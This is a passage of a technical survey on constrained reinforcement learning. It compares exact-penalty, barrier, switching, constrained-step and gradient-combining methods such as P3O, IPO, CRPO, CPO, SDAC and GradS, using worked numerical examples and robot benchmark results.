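| No division | 13.1 | 6.1 |

Normalising first gave the safest model, but the normalised version was already safer without any limits. Adding the limits cut harmful answers by 4.1 percentage points with normalisation and by 7.0 without it. Part of the normalised version's advantage probably comes from faster learning, since the runs lasted only 80 steps and it moved about twice as far from the starting model.

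*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation of the reward speeds up learning because it acts like a step size that adapts to each prompt. On this account, the variance of the reward on a prompt indicates how sharply the objective curves there. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems with one reward, the benefit was clearest in the middle of training.

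Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, divides the weighted sum by a number that depends on the correlations between the signals but not on their scales. If only one signal varies in a group, that number is 1, so the signal's weight no longer cancels. However, a cost with large values can still dominate the sum. On the programming tasks, CorrGRPO's average pass rate was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than GRPO's. Those tests used fixed weights and had no limits to meet.

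## Exact penalties, barriers and switching

A weighted sum penalises a cost even when it is far below its limit, and a learned multiplier can stay high after a violation has ended. Other methods respond to the current cost. Exact penalties apply only above the limit, while barrier penalties grow as the cost approaches it. Switching methods ignore the reward once a limit is exceeded, until every cost is back within its limit.

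### Why a finite coefficient can be enough

An exact penalty charges a fixed amount for each unit of excess, so the algorithm maximises

J_R(π) − κ Σ max(0, J_k(π) − d_k)

Suppose the agent can choose any cost x between 0 and 4, the limit is 1, and the return is 4x − x²/2. The return rises with x over this range, so the best feasible choice is x = 1, which gives a return of 3.5. The optimal multiplier is the slope of the return at that point, which is 3. The table shows the x that maximises the penalised return under three kinds of penalty. The quadratic penalty is half the coefficient times the square of the excess over the limit.

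| Coefficient | Weighted sum | Exact penalty | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 300 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |

The weighted sum gives the right answer only at a coefficient of 3. With the exact penalty, any coefficient from 3 upwards works, because each unit above the limit then adds more penalty than reward, and below the limit there is no penalty to push x lower. The quadratic penalty always leaves x somewhat above 1, just as it left the robot over its lava limit in the earlier example.

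An exact penalty can use one coefficient for all constraints if that coefficient exceeds the largest optimal multiplier. In the three-action example, the optimal multipliers are 0.8 and 0.6. No pair of fixed weights made the desired mix of actions the only maximiser, but an exact penalty with a coefficient of 0.81 on both costs does.

The coefficient may have to be much larger than the multiplier when the problem has a bulge. In the sine and cosine problem with a limit of 0.5, the exact penalty method minimises cos x + κ · max(0, sin x − 0.5). This objective is 0.866 at the right answer, π/6, and 0.5κ at the far end, π/2. The right answer is therefore the overall minimum only if κ is above 1.73, three times the multiplier of 0.577. If κ is between 0.577 and 1.73, π/6 is only a local minimum, which training might not find.

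The kink at the limit also makes training oscillate. In the first example, with κ = 20 and updates that move x by 0.01 times the slope, x rises from 0.99 to 1.02, drops to 0.85 in one update, and then needs five more updates to cross the limit again. A larger κ makes the drop deeper and also amplifies the sampling noise.

### P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the exact penalty to this field in an algorithm called P3O. It builds on PPO, a standard algorithm that limits each update by ignoring the gain from changing an action's probability beyond a set range. P3O adds κ times one term for each constraint:

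max(0, predicted change in cost k + (1 − γ)(J_k − d_k))

The prediction covers the update in progress, so the penalty can switch off partway through, once the predicted cost is back at its limit.

The P3O paper proves that its penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the penalty weight κ is at least the largest optimal multiplier. The proof assumes that the constrained solution also optimises the Lagrangian. This assumption fails in the sine and cosine problem and may not hold for the parameters of a neural network.

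A second result is a reason to avoid very large coefficients. The algorithm evaluates a new policy on states that the old policy visited. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to κ√δ times the number of constraints, where δ measures how far the policy has moved. A designer therefore needs a κ just large enough to enforce every limit, but has to choose it without knowing the multipliers in advance.

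Zhang, Shen and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with this problem. The algorithm can raise κ during each update until it reaches a maximum, or it can normalise the advantages and use one fixed κ for different tasks. They report stable results over a wide range of κ. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, P3O achieved a return of 254 with a cost of 46, under the limit of 50. PPO with a learned multiplier achieved 190 with a cost of 28, leaving almost half the allowance unused. On a second task, P3O again had the highest return, but its average cost of 0.51 slightly exceeded the limit of 0.5.

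They also tested two constraints at once, with an agent that had to reach a target while limiting its cost from contact with hazards to 25 and with pillars to 20. When the penalty covered only one cost, the agent kept that cost under its limit but broke the other limit. With both penalties, it met both limits by the end of training, at a lower return. At first it broke only the hazard limit, because it moved too randomly to reach the pillars. Once it had learned to move fast, the pillar limit began to matter, and the pillar penalty switched on without any retuning.

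A designer who wants to treat constraints differently needs more than one κ. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses P3O with a separate coefficient κ_j for each constraint, so the number of coefficients grows with K. It also normalises each cost and adds a correction so that the penalty still starts at the right limit. Apart from the effect of clipping, this divides the whole excess by the standard deviation of that cost's advantages. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a coefficient of 2 acts like 20, and its effect changes as the policy changes.

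### FCPO and IP3O

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact penalty within a policy update of limited size. When a method imposes the constraints directly on each update, the update has no solution if every feasible policy is too far away to reach in one step. The paper's algorithm, FCPO, gives each constraint a slack variable that measures how far the policy exceeds its limit, and penalises the total excess with one coefficient. The update then has a solution from any starting policy. FCPO finds it with ADMM, a method that splits the problem into simpler parts and solves them in turn.

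The paper proves that an idealised version of FCPO never increases the total excess if the coefficient is large enough, and that once the policy meets its limits, the return improves without breaking them. With several constraints, however, the total excess can fall while one violation gets worse. This happens if the excess time in lava falls by 2 percentage points and the excess time with low energy rises by 1. The practical version replaces the proof's cautious terms with a fixed limit on the update, because those terms would make the steps very small. Sun and colleagues report better returns and constraint satisfaction than their baselines on most tasks.

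IP3O, from Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, smooths the kink. Above the limit, its penalty is η times the excess, as in P3O. Below the limit, the excess x is negative and the penalty becomes

η · α(exp(x/α) − 1)

This penalty is also negative inside the limit, so the agent earns a bonus for staying there. The bonus levels off at ηα, which keeps the agent from becoming ever more cautious. The slope at the limit is η from either side, and it falls to 37% of η at a distance α inside.

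But the bonus also changes the best policy. In the one-variable example, with η = 6 and α = 0.5, the best x is about 0.70 instead of 1, and the return falls from 3.5 to about 2.6. With α = 0.1, the best x is 0.93. Hazra and colleagues state that the method solves the original problem whenever η is at least the largest multiplier. In this example, it does so only if η equals the multiplier. Their separate error bound does allow for a loss that grows with η, α and the number of constraints.

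Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on simulated robots that had to run under a speed limit, and it kept within the limit of 25. Two other methods earned more reward on some of the robots but broke the limit. Hazra and colleagues used α = 0.5 for running and 0.1 for navigation, so the setting seems to depend on the task.

### IPO's logarithmic barrier

A barrier penalises the policy before it reaches the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add the logarithm of the remaining allowance for each constraint, divided by a sharpness parameter t:

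J_R(π) + (1/t) Σ log(d_k − J_k(π))

In practice, PPO's clipped objective replaces J_R. As a cost approaches its limit, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The gradient of the barrier acts like a weight of 1/(t(d_k − J_k)) on cost k. With t = 20, the weight is 0.1 when the remaining allowance, d_k − J_k, is 0.5, 1 when it is 0.05, and 10 when it is 0.005. The weights therefore adjust to each cost without any multipliers to learn.

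The barrier keeps the policy slightly inside its limits, which reduces its return somewhat. The paper bounds this loss at K/t, where K is the number of constraints. In the one-variable example, the best x is 0.70 at t = 1 and 0.967 at t = 10, with losses of 0.95 and just under 0.1, so the bound is nearly tight. With five constraints, t has to be five times as large for the same guarantee. The bound relies on the same assumption as P3O's proof, that a point where the Lagrangian's gradient is zero is also its optimum.

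A sharper barrier leaves a smaller gap, but the penalty rises more suddenly near the limit. Liu, Ding and Liu found that raising t increased both reward and cost and slowed convergence. Because the effect always went in the same direction, they could search for t by bisection, starting from the largest possible return, and needed only a few tries. All the constraints share one t, so the search doesn't grow with the number of constraints, K, as a grid search over weights does.

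Both Zhang, Shen and colleagues and *CSPO* point out that the barrier needs a feasible starting policy, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. With several constraints, the first policy has to meet every limit at once. This rules out many useful requirements, such as keeping a marker in view 90% of the time or reaching the goal in 99% of episodes, because untrained robots don't meet them.

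Noise can cause the same failure later. Suppose the robot's true share of time in lava is 0.8%, against a limit of 1%. In a batch of 2,500 independent steps, the measured share reaches or exceeds the limit about 15% of the time, which leaves the barrier undefined.

In the IPO paper's own test with two constraints, an agent collected apples while limiting how many bombs and mines it picked up, and it met both limits in all three versions of the task. In a separate test with a loose limit of one bomb per game, IPO ended at about 0.25 bombs, while constrained policy optimisation used the whole allowance for about the same reward. The barrier always gives the agent an incentive to stay a little further from the limit, which is useful if it doesn't lower the reward but wasteful if it does.

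The results are worse on legged robots. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite a study in which a four-legged robot trained with IPO violated its constraints about 1,300 times per 1,000 episodes. In their own simulation with two tilt limits, they tried a quadratic and a logarithmic barrier with fixed weights. Neither kept the robot within the limits throughout training, although an ordinary fixed penalty did.

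### A barrier that continues past the limit

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the undefined region by replacing the last part of the barrier with a straight line. The penalty follows the logarithm until the remaining allowance falls to 1/τ², then continues past the limit with a constant slope of τ. With τ = 10, the line starts at a remaining allowance of 0.01.

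Past the limit, this is an exact penalty with coefficient τ, and it doesn't need a feasible starting point. But τ now sets the sharpness of the barrier and also has to exceed the optimal multiplier. In the one-variable example, τ = 10 gives x = 0.967, the same as IPO with t = 10, but τ = 2 gives x = 2, twice the limit.

Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring near the boundary, which brings several more settings, including its weight and two numbers that determine where it switches on. The bonus is larger for actions that change the cost a lot. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount, although the paper says the bonus doesn't reward unsafe behaviour. The gap to the best return is guaranteed to be at most K/τ plus a term for the bonus.

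The paper reports markedly fewer violations and more stable training. It also claims that from any starting policy, its method's advantage over Lagrangian methods in accumulated violations grows without bound. This can't be true in general, because if the constraint is loose enough, neither method ever violates it.

### One pass of CRPO

Switching methods optimise either the reward or one cost at each update, instead of a weighted sum. CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimisation, 2021) follows the reward gradient when no cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance. Otherwise, it follows the gradient that reduces one of the violated costs.

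Suppose the robot may spend at most 1% of its time in lava, 1% with low energy and 10% without the marker in view, with a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points on each limit. When several limits are broken, this version picks the one exceeded by the largest proportion. The measurements are made up.

| Update | Lava | Low energy | Marker out of view | The update follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.8% | 9.0% | Lava |
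| 2 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 9.4% | Low energy |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% | Lava |
| 4 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 10.3% | Marker |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9.9% | Reward |
| 6 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 10.0% | Lava |

Switching methods don't need a multiplier to build up, so they respond to a violation immediately and stop responding as soon as it ends. A cost with a huge gradient can't outweigh another, because no update combines the two. Duplicate costs do little harm, since an update that corrects one also corrects the other.

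But only one of these six updates improved the robot's performance, and it broke the lava limit again. This is typical near a solution, where the reward gradient points out of the feasible region, so the policy repeatedly crosses the boundary and comes back. A wider tolerance makes the switches less frequent but permits larger violations. Soft switching, which blends the reward and cost gradients near the limit, makes the switches less abrupt.

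The share of updates left for the reward depends on the optimal multipliers. If all updates use the same step size and the policy hovers around the solution, the reward and cost updates have to cancel on average. For every reward update, there must then be λ_k updates on cost k, and the reward's share is

1 / (1 + Σ λ_k)

With one active constraint and a multiplier of 1, half of the updates improve the reward. With five such constraints, one in six does.

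Conflict between costs slows training further. In the earlier two-parameter example, with the lava and energy directions scaled to length 1, an update that lowers one cost by 1 unit raises the other by 0.8. A pair of updates, one for each cost, therefore lowers both by only 0.2. Lowering both by a full unit takes ten updates, compared with two if the costs didn't interfere.

### What switching can guarantee

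For an idealised problem, a short calculation gives a guarantee. Assume that the return is a concave function of the policy's parameters and every cost is convex, that the algorithm knows all the values and gradients exactly, and that no gradient is longer than G. Training starts at a distance D from the best feasible parameters and makes T updates with a step size of D/(G√T). If the tolerance is DG/√T, two things follow:

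- at least one update follows the reward, and no policy that receives a reward update exceeds a limit by more than the tolerance
- the average return of those policies is within the tolerance of the best feasible return.

The reason is that each update on a violated cost moves the parameters closer to the best feasible ones, so these updates must eventually stop. With D and G both equal to 1, 10,000 updates guarantee an accuracy of 0.01, and 40,000 guarantee 0.005. The number of constraints doesn't appear in the bound, but it affects how much of the training goes to the reward.

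Neural network policies don't satisfy these assumptions, and real algorithms work with noisy estimates. Also, the guarantee is only for the average over the reward updates, so the last policy may have just crossed a limit.

CRPO has had mixed results on robots. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite the same study as finding that CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes, which is better than IPO but still nearly one per episode. A later variant that gives more weight to high-penalty actions had about 300. They add that the results depended on the tolerance. Switching reacts quickly, but only after the measured cost exceeds the limit.

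### CSPO's correction for steepness

A large violation doesn't always call for a large correction. If the cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters, a small step is enough, and a big one overshoots. *CSPO* (2026) bases its correction on the shortest step that would bring the cost back to its limit if the cost changed in a straight line. For an excess g and a cost gradient ∇g, that step has length

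g / ‖∇g‖

An excess of 10 requires a step of length 2 if the gradient has length 5, but only 0.2 if it has length 50. Because the estimates are noisy, CSPO aims for a fraction α of this distance. It adds the correction to an ordinary learned multiplier, so above the limit the total weight on the cost is

λ + α · g / ‖∇g‖²

The second term comes from a quadratic penalty with coefficient α/‖∇g‖². As in the augmented Lagrangian method, the learned multiplier supplies the weight needed at the limit, so α can stay between 0 and 1.

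Unlike the multiplier's step size, the correction doesn't depend on the cost's units, because changing the units scales the excess and the gradient by the same factor. This should help when there are several costs.

The paper compares CSPO with 11 other methods on nine simulated tasks, each with one cost limit of 25. The table shows how many epochs (rounds of 20,000 steps) a policy took on average to get back within its limit after a violation. APPO combines a multiplier with an ordinary quadratic penalty, while PPO-Lagrangian uses only the multiplier.

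| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CarGoal | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 4.2 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 |
| Swimmer | 4.4 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on every task, but APPO recovered faster than CSPO on three of the five running and swimming tasks. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding any immediate penalty to the multiplier, and less from adjusting that penalty for steepness. The paper attributes CSPO's slower recoveries to deliberate caution where the cost is steep. On Ant, recovery took 3.6 epochs where the cost was flattest and 5.3 where it was steepest.

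CSPO's returns were also strong, though some leads were small. On PointGoal its return was 23.8, compared with 23.1 for APPO, and both met the limit. But on HalfCheetah its return was about 2,000, while two other methods reached about 2,800 or more within the limit.

The experiments used α = 0.85 for running and swimming and 0.3 for navigation. An automatic rule instead sets α to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. It kept costs about as close to their limits as the fixed values did, but didn't consistently improve the return.

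With several constraints, CSPO's formula adds a separate correction for each cost. If the lava cost were included twice, the correction would double, so the target with an α of 0.85 would be 1.7 times the distance back to the limit. The paper leaves the extension to several constraints for future work.

### Settings that remain

Every method here needs K thresholds. The table lists what else the designer must choose, excluding the learning algorithm's ordinary settings.

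| Method | Remaining settings | Does their number grow with K? |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | Coefficient κ | No, unless each constraint has its own |
| FCPO | Coefficient, limit on each update | No |
| IP3O | Coefficient η, bonus size α | No |
| IPO | Sharpness t | No |
| Preemptive penalty | Sharpness τ, settings of the exploration bonus | No |
| CRPO | Tolerance | Only if the costs have different scales |
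| CSPO | Fraction α, dual step size, initial multiplier | Yes, if set separately for each constraint |

Sharing one κ across constraints, like sharing one dual step size, is safest when the costs have similar scales. Even then, κ must exceed the largest multiplier, and the other multipliers may be tiny because some limits reduce reward more than others.

There is little evidence on how these methods perform with several limits. The P3O and IPO papers each tested two at once, and Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong included CRPO in a comparison with two tilt limits. Yao and colleagues also used CRPO as a baseline in experiments with several constraints. With two limits, one shared coefficient replaces only two weights, so the two-limit tests provide little evidence about larger problems, where sharing a coefficient would save the most work.

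## Constrained update steps and ways of combining gradients

Constrained update methods avoid the lag of learned multipliers by solving a small optimisation problem at each update. The problem includes the designer's limits, and its solution sets the weight of each cost for that update only. Other methods keep the multipliers but change how the algorithm combines the cost gradients.

### How CPO chooses a step

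Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the return and the costs with straight-line approximations around the current policy. Let Δ be the change to the policy's parameters, g_R the reward gradient and g_k the gradient of cost k. The update solves

maximise g_R · Δ

subject to g_k · Δ ≤ d_k − J_k for k = 1, …, K, and ½ Δᵀ F Δ ≤ δ

The first line is the predicted gain in return. Each cost inequality keeps the predicted rise in that cost within its remaining allowance. The last condition is the trust region, which keeps the step short enough for the approximations to be useful. The Fisher information matrix, F, converts a change in the parameters into an approximate change in the action probabilities, so the trust region limits how much the update can change the robot's behavior.

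For example, a policy might have two parameters and a limit of 0.1 on the Euclidean length of each step. The reward gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the lava-cost gradient is (0, 1), so raising the second parameter earns more reward but also takes the robot into lava more often. The best step depends on how much of the lava allowance is left.

| Remaining lava allowance | Best step | Change in reward | Coefficient on lava |
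|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (0.060, 0.080) | +0.100 | 0 |
| 0.02 | (0.098, 0.020) | +0.075 | 0.68 |
| 0 | (0.100, 0) | +0.060 | 0.80 |
| −0.05 | (0.087, −0.050) | +0.012 | 1.15 |
| −0.15 | None | | |

Each step points along the reward gradient minus a coefficient times the lava gradient, so the coefficient acts as a penalty weight. It is zero when the step cannot reach the limit and grows as the allowance runs out. The solver computes the coefficient, so nobody has to choose it or set a separate step size for it. With several costs, the solver finds all the coefficients together.

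The natural gradient of a quantity, F⁻¹g, is the direction that changes it fastest for a given change in behaviour. Lim and Yoo prove that the best step is always a combination of the natural gradients of the reward and the K costs, so the solver has to find only K + 1 numbers, even if the network has millions of parameters. With one constraint, a formula gives these numbers, but with several, the solver also has to determine which constraints limit the step.

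### Where the small problem fails

In the last row of the table, the lava cost is 0.15 above its limit, and a step of length 0.1 can lower it by at most 0.1. No step meets the condition, so the problem has no solution.

With several costs, this can happen after much smaller violations. Suppose there is also an energy cost with gradient (0.6, −0.8), which conflicts with the lava cost, and both costs are 0.05 above their limits. A step of length 0.05 would correct either violation alone. The shortest step that corrects both is (−0.15, −0.05), which has length 0.158 and lies outside the trust region.

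The algorithm then needs a fallback. In the version of CPO that Lim and Yoo tested, which they say follows the original implementation, the fallback uses the sum of the violated costs' gradients. It therefore has the same faults as a plain sum when the policy is breaking several limits.

Nearly parallel cost gradients cause a different difficulty. If two limits both restrict the step and their gradients have length 1 and cosine ρ, the solver finds their coefficients from two equations:

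λ_1 + ρλ_2 = b_1

ρλ_1 + λ_2 = b_2

Here b_1 and b_2 depend on the estimated gradients and allowances. Subtracting one equation from the other gives λ_1 − λ_2 = (b_1 − b_2)/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in b_1 − b_2 changes the difference between the coefficients by 1. Much of this change cancels when the algorithm adds the weighted gradients, because the two gradients are almost the same vector, but the combined penalty changes by about 0.07, seven times the original error.

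Even an exact solution can break a limit, because the real costs are nonlinear. Lim and Yoo show that a cost that meets its limit in the linear model can exceed it after the step by up to Lδ, where L bounds the curvature. With L = 5 and δ = 0.001, the excess can reach 0.005, which is half of a 1% limit on time in lava. This bound assumes that the gradients and current costs are known exactly, so sampling errors can add to the excess.

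### Correcting one limit after another

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), from 2020, first takes the best step for the reward and then moves the result to the nearest point that meets the constraint. With several constraints, it can make these corrections one at a time, but Lim and Yoo point out that the result then depends on their order.

In the two-parameter example with both allowances set to zero, the reward step is (0.06, 0.08). Correcting it for lava first gives (0.06, 0), which would raise the energy cost by 0.036. Correcting that for energy gives (0.038, 0.029), which would raise the lava cost by 0.029 and break the lava limit. In the opposite order, the energy correction changes nothing because the reward step already lowers the energy cost. The lava correction then gives (0.06, 0), which breaks the energy limit.

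The correct step here is zero, because any step that raises the reward also raises at least one of the costs. Solving for both limits together would give this answer. Each correction also shortens the step, here from 0.1 to 0.06 and then to 0.048, so many corrections in a row can leave little progress on the reward.

### SDAC's recovery step

A method called SDAC (safe distributional actor-critic) replaces the fallback with a second small problem. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) describe it in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*. When no step in the trust region meets every limit, the algorithm ignores the reward and looks for the shortest step that satisfies

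g_k · Δ ≤ −c_k for every cost k

The required reduction, c_k, is the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit, plus a safety margin ζ. c_k is capped at the largest reduction that a step within the trust region could achieve for that cost alone. If the resulting step is too long, the algorithm shortens it and keeps its direction. Kim and colleagues call this method gradient integration.

When the lava and energy costs are both far above their limits, the required reduction in each is capped at 0.1. The shortest step that achieves both reductions is (−0.3, −0.1). Scaled down to length 0.1, this step lowers each cost by 0.032. Two such steps lower each cost by 0.063, while two steps that correct the costs in turn, as CRPO does, lower each by 0.02.

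The cap also keeps a long gradient from dominating the step. If the lava gradient were ten times as long, the cap on its required reduction would also be ten times as large, and the step would stay the same. This applies while the cap limits the required reduction, which is usually when the violation is large.

The margin ζ sets the targets for recovery below the limits. Kim and colleagues recommend making it as large as possible, and in their robot tests they set it equal to the smallest threshold, so the target for the tightest limits is a cost of zero. During recovery, a cost that already meets its limit must still fall if it is within ζ of that limit, which makes recovery more cautious than the designer's limits require.

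Gradient integration provably reaches a policy within all its limits after a finite number of updates if, among other assumptions, every cost is a convex function of the policy's parameters and the trust region is small enough. Kim and colleagues call the assumptions reasonable because research on multi-task learning often makes them, but convexity rarely holds for a neural network. They also tried to show that gradient integration is faster than correcting one cost at a time, but they assumed that the advantages are normally distributed, which they concede is not the case.

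### Tests of SDAC on legged robots

Kim and colleagues compared SDAC with other methods by training three simulated robots, one two-legged and two four-legged, to follow speed commands under three limits. Each robot could spend at most 2.5% of the time tilted more than 15 degrees and at most 2.5% with its body too low, and its feet had to keep roughly to a set rhythm. SDAC earned the highest reward on all three robots and, on average, needed about half as many training steps as the next-best method to meet all the limits.

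SDAC also uses more elaborate critics than some of its rivals, so the overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recovery step. Kim and colleagues tested that step separately on the two-legged robot by replacing gradient integration with corrections to the first, second and third violated cost in order. Gradient integration met the limits sooner, and its training curves were steadier.

Kim and colleagues also compared SDAC with a weighted penalty on one of the four-legged robots. They used a Bayesian optimisation tool to try 63 settings of the three weights, then trained agents with the best five. These agents struggled to meet the limit on body height, while SDAC met all three limits. However, the tool searched only for the highest reward, so a search that ranked feasible agents first might have done better.

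### GradS step by step

GradS (gradient shaping) keeps the learned multipliers but changes what the algorithm does with the cost gradients. Yao and colleagues designed it for redundant and conflicting costs, whose gradients point in nearly the same or in opposing directions. At each update, it does the following:

1. Multiply each cost's gradient by its multiplier, and shuffle the costs into a random order.
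2. Put the first gradient into a set of candidates.
3. Go through the others in order. Add a gradient only if its cosine with every gradient already in the set lies between −σ and κ.
4. Draw one gradient at random from the set.
5. Multiply it by the number of candidates divided by the number of costs, and use it in place of the sum of all the cost gradients.

Suppose there are three costs: lava, heat damage, which duplicates lava, and energy, whose gradient is at right angles to the other two. The set always contains energy and whichever of lava and heat came first. The algorithm picks energy half of the time and the lava or heat cost the other half, so the duplicate no longer counts twice.

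The filter works less well if energy conflicts with the other two costs, because whichever cost comes first then excludes the others and is the only one left in the set. Lava or heat comes first in two out of three updates and energy in only one, so the duplicate again doubles the emphasis on lava.

The rescaling in the last step weakens the penalties. Averaged over the random draw, the penalty is the sum of the candidates divided by the number of costs, so with three costs and nothing filtered out, it is a third of the plain sum. The multipliers can grow to compensate, but until they do, the agent is freer to explore.

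Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how large the penalty gradient remains on average over training. One term is G² times the average number of gradients the filter removes per update, where G is the assumed maximum length of a cost gradient. Leaving the multipliers aside, the squared gradient can't exceed G² anyway, so the bound is uninformative once that average reaches one. They regard the leftover noise as helpful, since it can move the policy out of a poor local optimum.

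### What GradS achieved

In the main tests, agents earned reward for moving in a circle. Yao and colleagues combined GradS with four learning algorithms and compared it with three other ways of using the cost gradients: the plain sum, one gradient drawn at random (a variant of CRPO with multipliers), and the gradient of the worst-violated cost. The table shows the results for a simulated ball with limits on leaving the boundary, going too fast and going too slowly. Each entry gives the reward and then the worst cost as a multiple of its limit, so a second number of 1 or less means the agent met every limit.

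| Learning algorithm | Plain sum | Random cost | Worst cost | GradS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.5; 1.02 | 339; 1.85 | 28.9; 1.84 | 214; 0.98 |
| TRPO | 262; 1.09 | 654; 3.66 | 14.4; 1.32 | 310; 0.93 |
| SAC | 0.1; 3.57 | 855; 3.12 | −10.9; 3.14 | 253; 0.14 |
| DDPG | 355; 1.04 | 937; 3.06 | 363; 0.93 | 395; 1.04 |

Drawing a cost at random earned the most reward but broke the limits badly. With PPO, GradS earned five times as much as the plain sum and stayed just within its limits. With DDPG the advantage nearly disappears, since penalising the worst cost earned 363 within the limits and GradS earned 395 slightly above them. (The averages that the paper prints under such rows are not always right. For the random draw it gives an average reward of 504, but the four rows average 696.)

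Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison with a car and a drone, which makes 12 combinations of agent and learning algorithm with three limits. GradS met every limit on average in eight of them and earned more reward than the plain sum in all 12. The plain sum met the limits in none, and each of the other two methods met them in one. But the results varied a lot between runs. With the car and SAC, for example, GradS averaged 1.18 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.22.

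With only the boundary and top-speed limits, the results were more mixed. A drone trained with PPO earned 253 with GradS and 138 with the plain sum, both within the limits. But a ball trained with TRPO exceeded a limit by 20% with GradS and by only 1% with the plain sum.

It is unclear why GradS was so much safer than the random draw. At the same multipliers, GradS gives no cost a larger average weight than the random draw does, and the two methods are identical when the filter removes nothing. Yao and colleagues explain that a random draw can pick one kind of cost too often when many costs are redundant, but this fits tasks with many near-copies better than a task with three different costs. The multipliers may have developed differently under the two methods.

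Lim and Yoo later ran GradS with PPO, using the code Yao and colleagues released, and had less success. On the circle tasks with two limits, the agents didn't follow the circle reliably. GradS also doesn't remove the need to tune the multipliers, which came from PID controllers in these runs. Lim and Yoo tried 30 combinations of the three controller gains on the three-limit ball task, with five seeds each, and only a narrow range of the integral gain, around 0.001, kept the costs fairly stable near their limits.

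### Projection and soft switching

An algorithm can remove only the conflicting part of a gradient instead of dropping the whole gradient. In the two-parameter example, the reward gradient is r = (0.6, 0.8) and the lava gradient is c = (0, 1). The part of r that raises the lava cost is (r · c)c = (0, 0.8). Subtracting it leaves (0.6, 0). A step in this direction still raises the reward by 0.36 per unit of step size and leaves the lava cost unchanged.

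The same operation also corrects the direction that lowers the lava cost, (0, −1). Removing the part that lowers the reward gives (0.48, −0.36). The average of the two corrected directions is (0.54, −0.18), which raises the reward and lowers the lava cost by 0.18 each.

This average still raises the reward when the lava gradient is longer. If c were (0, 10), the average would be (2.7, −1.8), and the reward would rise by 0.18. The plain average of the uncorrected directions would be (0.3, −4.6), which would lower the reward by 3.5.

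Gu and colleagues introduced PCRPO in 2024, in a different paper from *Safe and Balanced*. It uses this idea to soften the switches in CRPO. PCRPO has two thresholds around each limit, which Lim and Yoo's version for the circle tasks sets at 75% and 125% of the limit. With these thresholds and a 1% limit on time in lava, the algorithm follows the reward gradient alone below 0.75% and the lava cost gradient alone above 1.25%. In between, it combines the two gradients and removes the conflict between them. The policy can then settle near the limit without alternating between full reward steps and full cost steps.

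With several costs, Lim and Yoo's version picks one at random in the middle zone and removes only the conflict with that cost, so the update can still raise the others. For example, the corrected direction (0.6, 0) leaves the lava cost unchanged but raises the energy cost by 0.36. In their tests on legged robots with three limits, PCRPO did not converge reliably. This may be partly due to their implementation, which they wrote themselves because they found no public code.

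### Directions that improve every goal

Conflict-averse methods look for one direction that improves all the goals. One way to find it is to take the shortest weighted average of the goals' gradients, using nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every goal.

The directions that lower the lava and energy costs are (0, −1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their shortest weighted average is (−0.3, −0.1), with a weight of one half on each. This is the same direction that gradient integration gave, and it lowers both costs equally.

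Unlike a plain sum, the shortest average gives more weight to shorter gradients. If the lava gradient is ten times as long, the lava weight drops to 0.08 and the direction becomes (−0.55, −0.03). The two costs still fall by equal numbers of units. But if the gradient is longer only because the units changed, each unit of step length reduces the real lava cost by less than a fifth as much as before. Gradient integration avoids this problem while its caps are in force.

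Two methods apply the conflict-averse idea to agents with several rewards as well as limits. CoMOGA (2024) treats improving each reward as a constraint on the update, and solves for these constraints and the safety limits together. When a hard limit is broken, CR-MOPO, the algorithm in *Safe and Balanced*, uses only that limit's gradient. Once the hard limits hold, it uses a conflict-averse combination of the gradients for the remaining goals.

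### Weights computed from noisy gradients

All these methods calculate their weights from the same gradients they apply them to, so noise in the gradients biases the update. Lim and Yoo cite 2022 research by Zhou and others in which the correlation between adaptive weights and noisy gradients could stop training from converging.

A small example shows where the bias comes from. Two goals have the same true gradient, of length 1. The algorithm computes the first exactly but estimates the second as 0.5 in half the batches and 1.5 in the other half. With fixed weights of one half, the combined gradient is 0.75 or 1.25, which averages to the correct value of 1. The shortest weighted average puts all the weight on the shorter gradient, so it is 0.5 or 1, which averages to 0.75.

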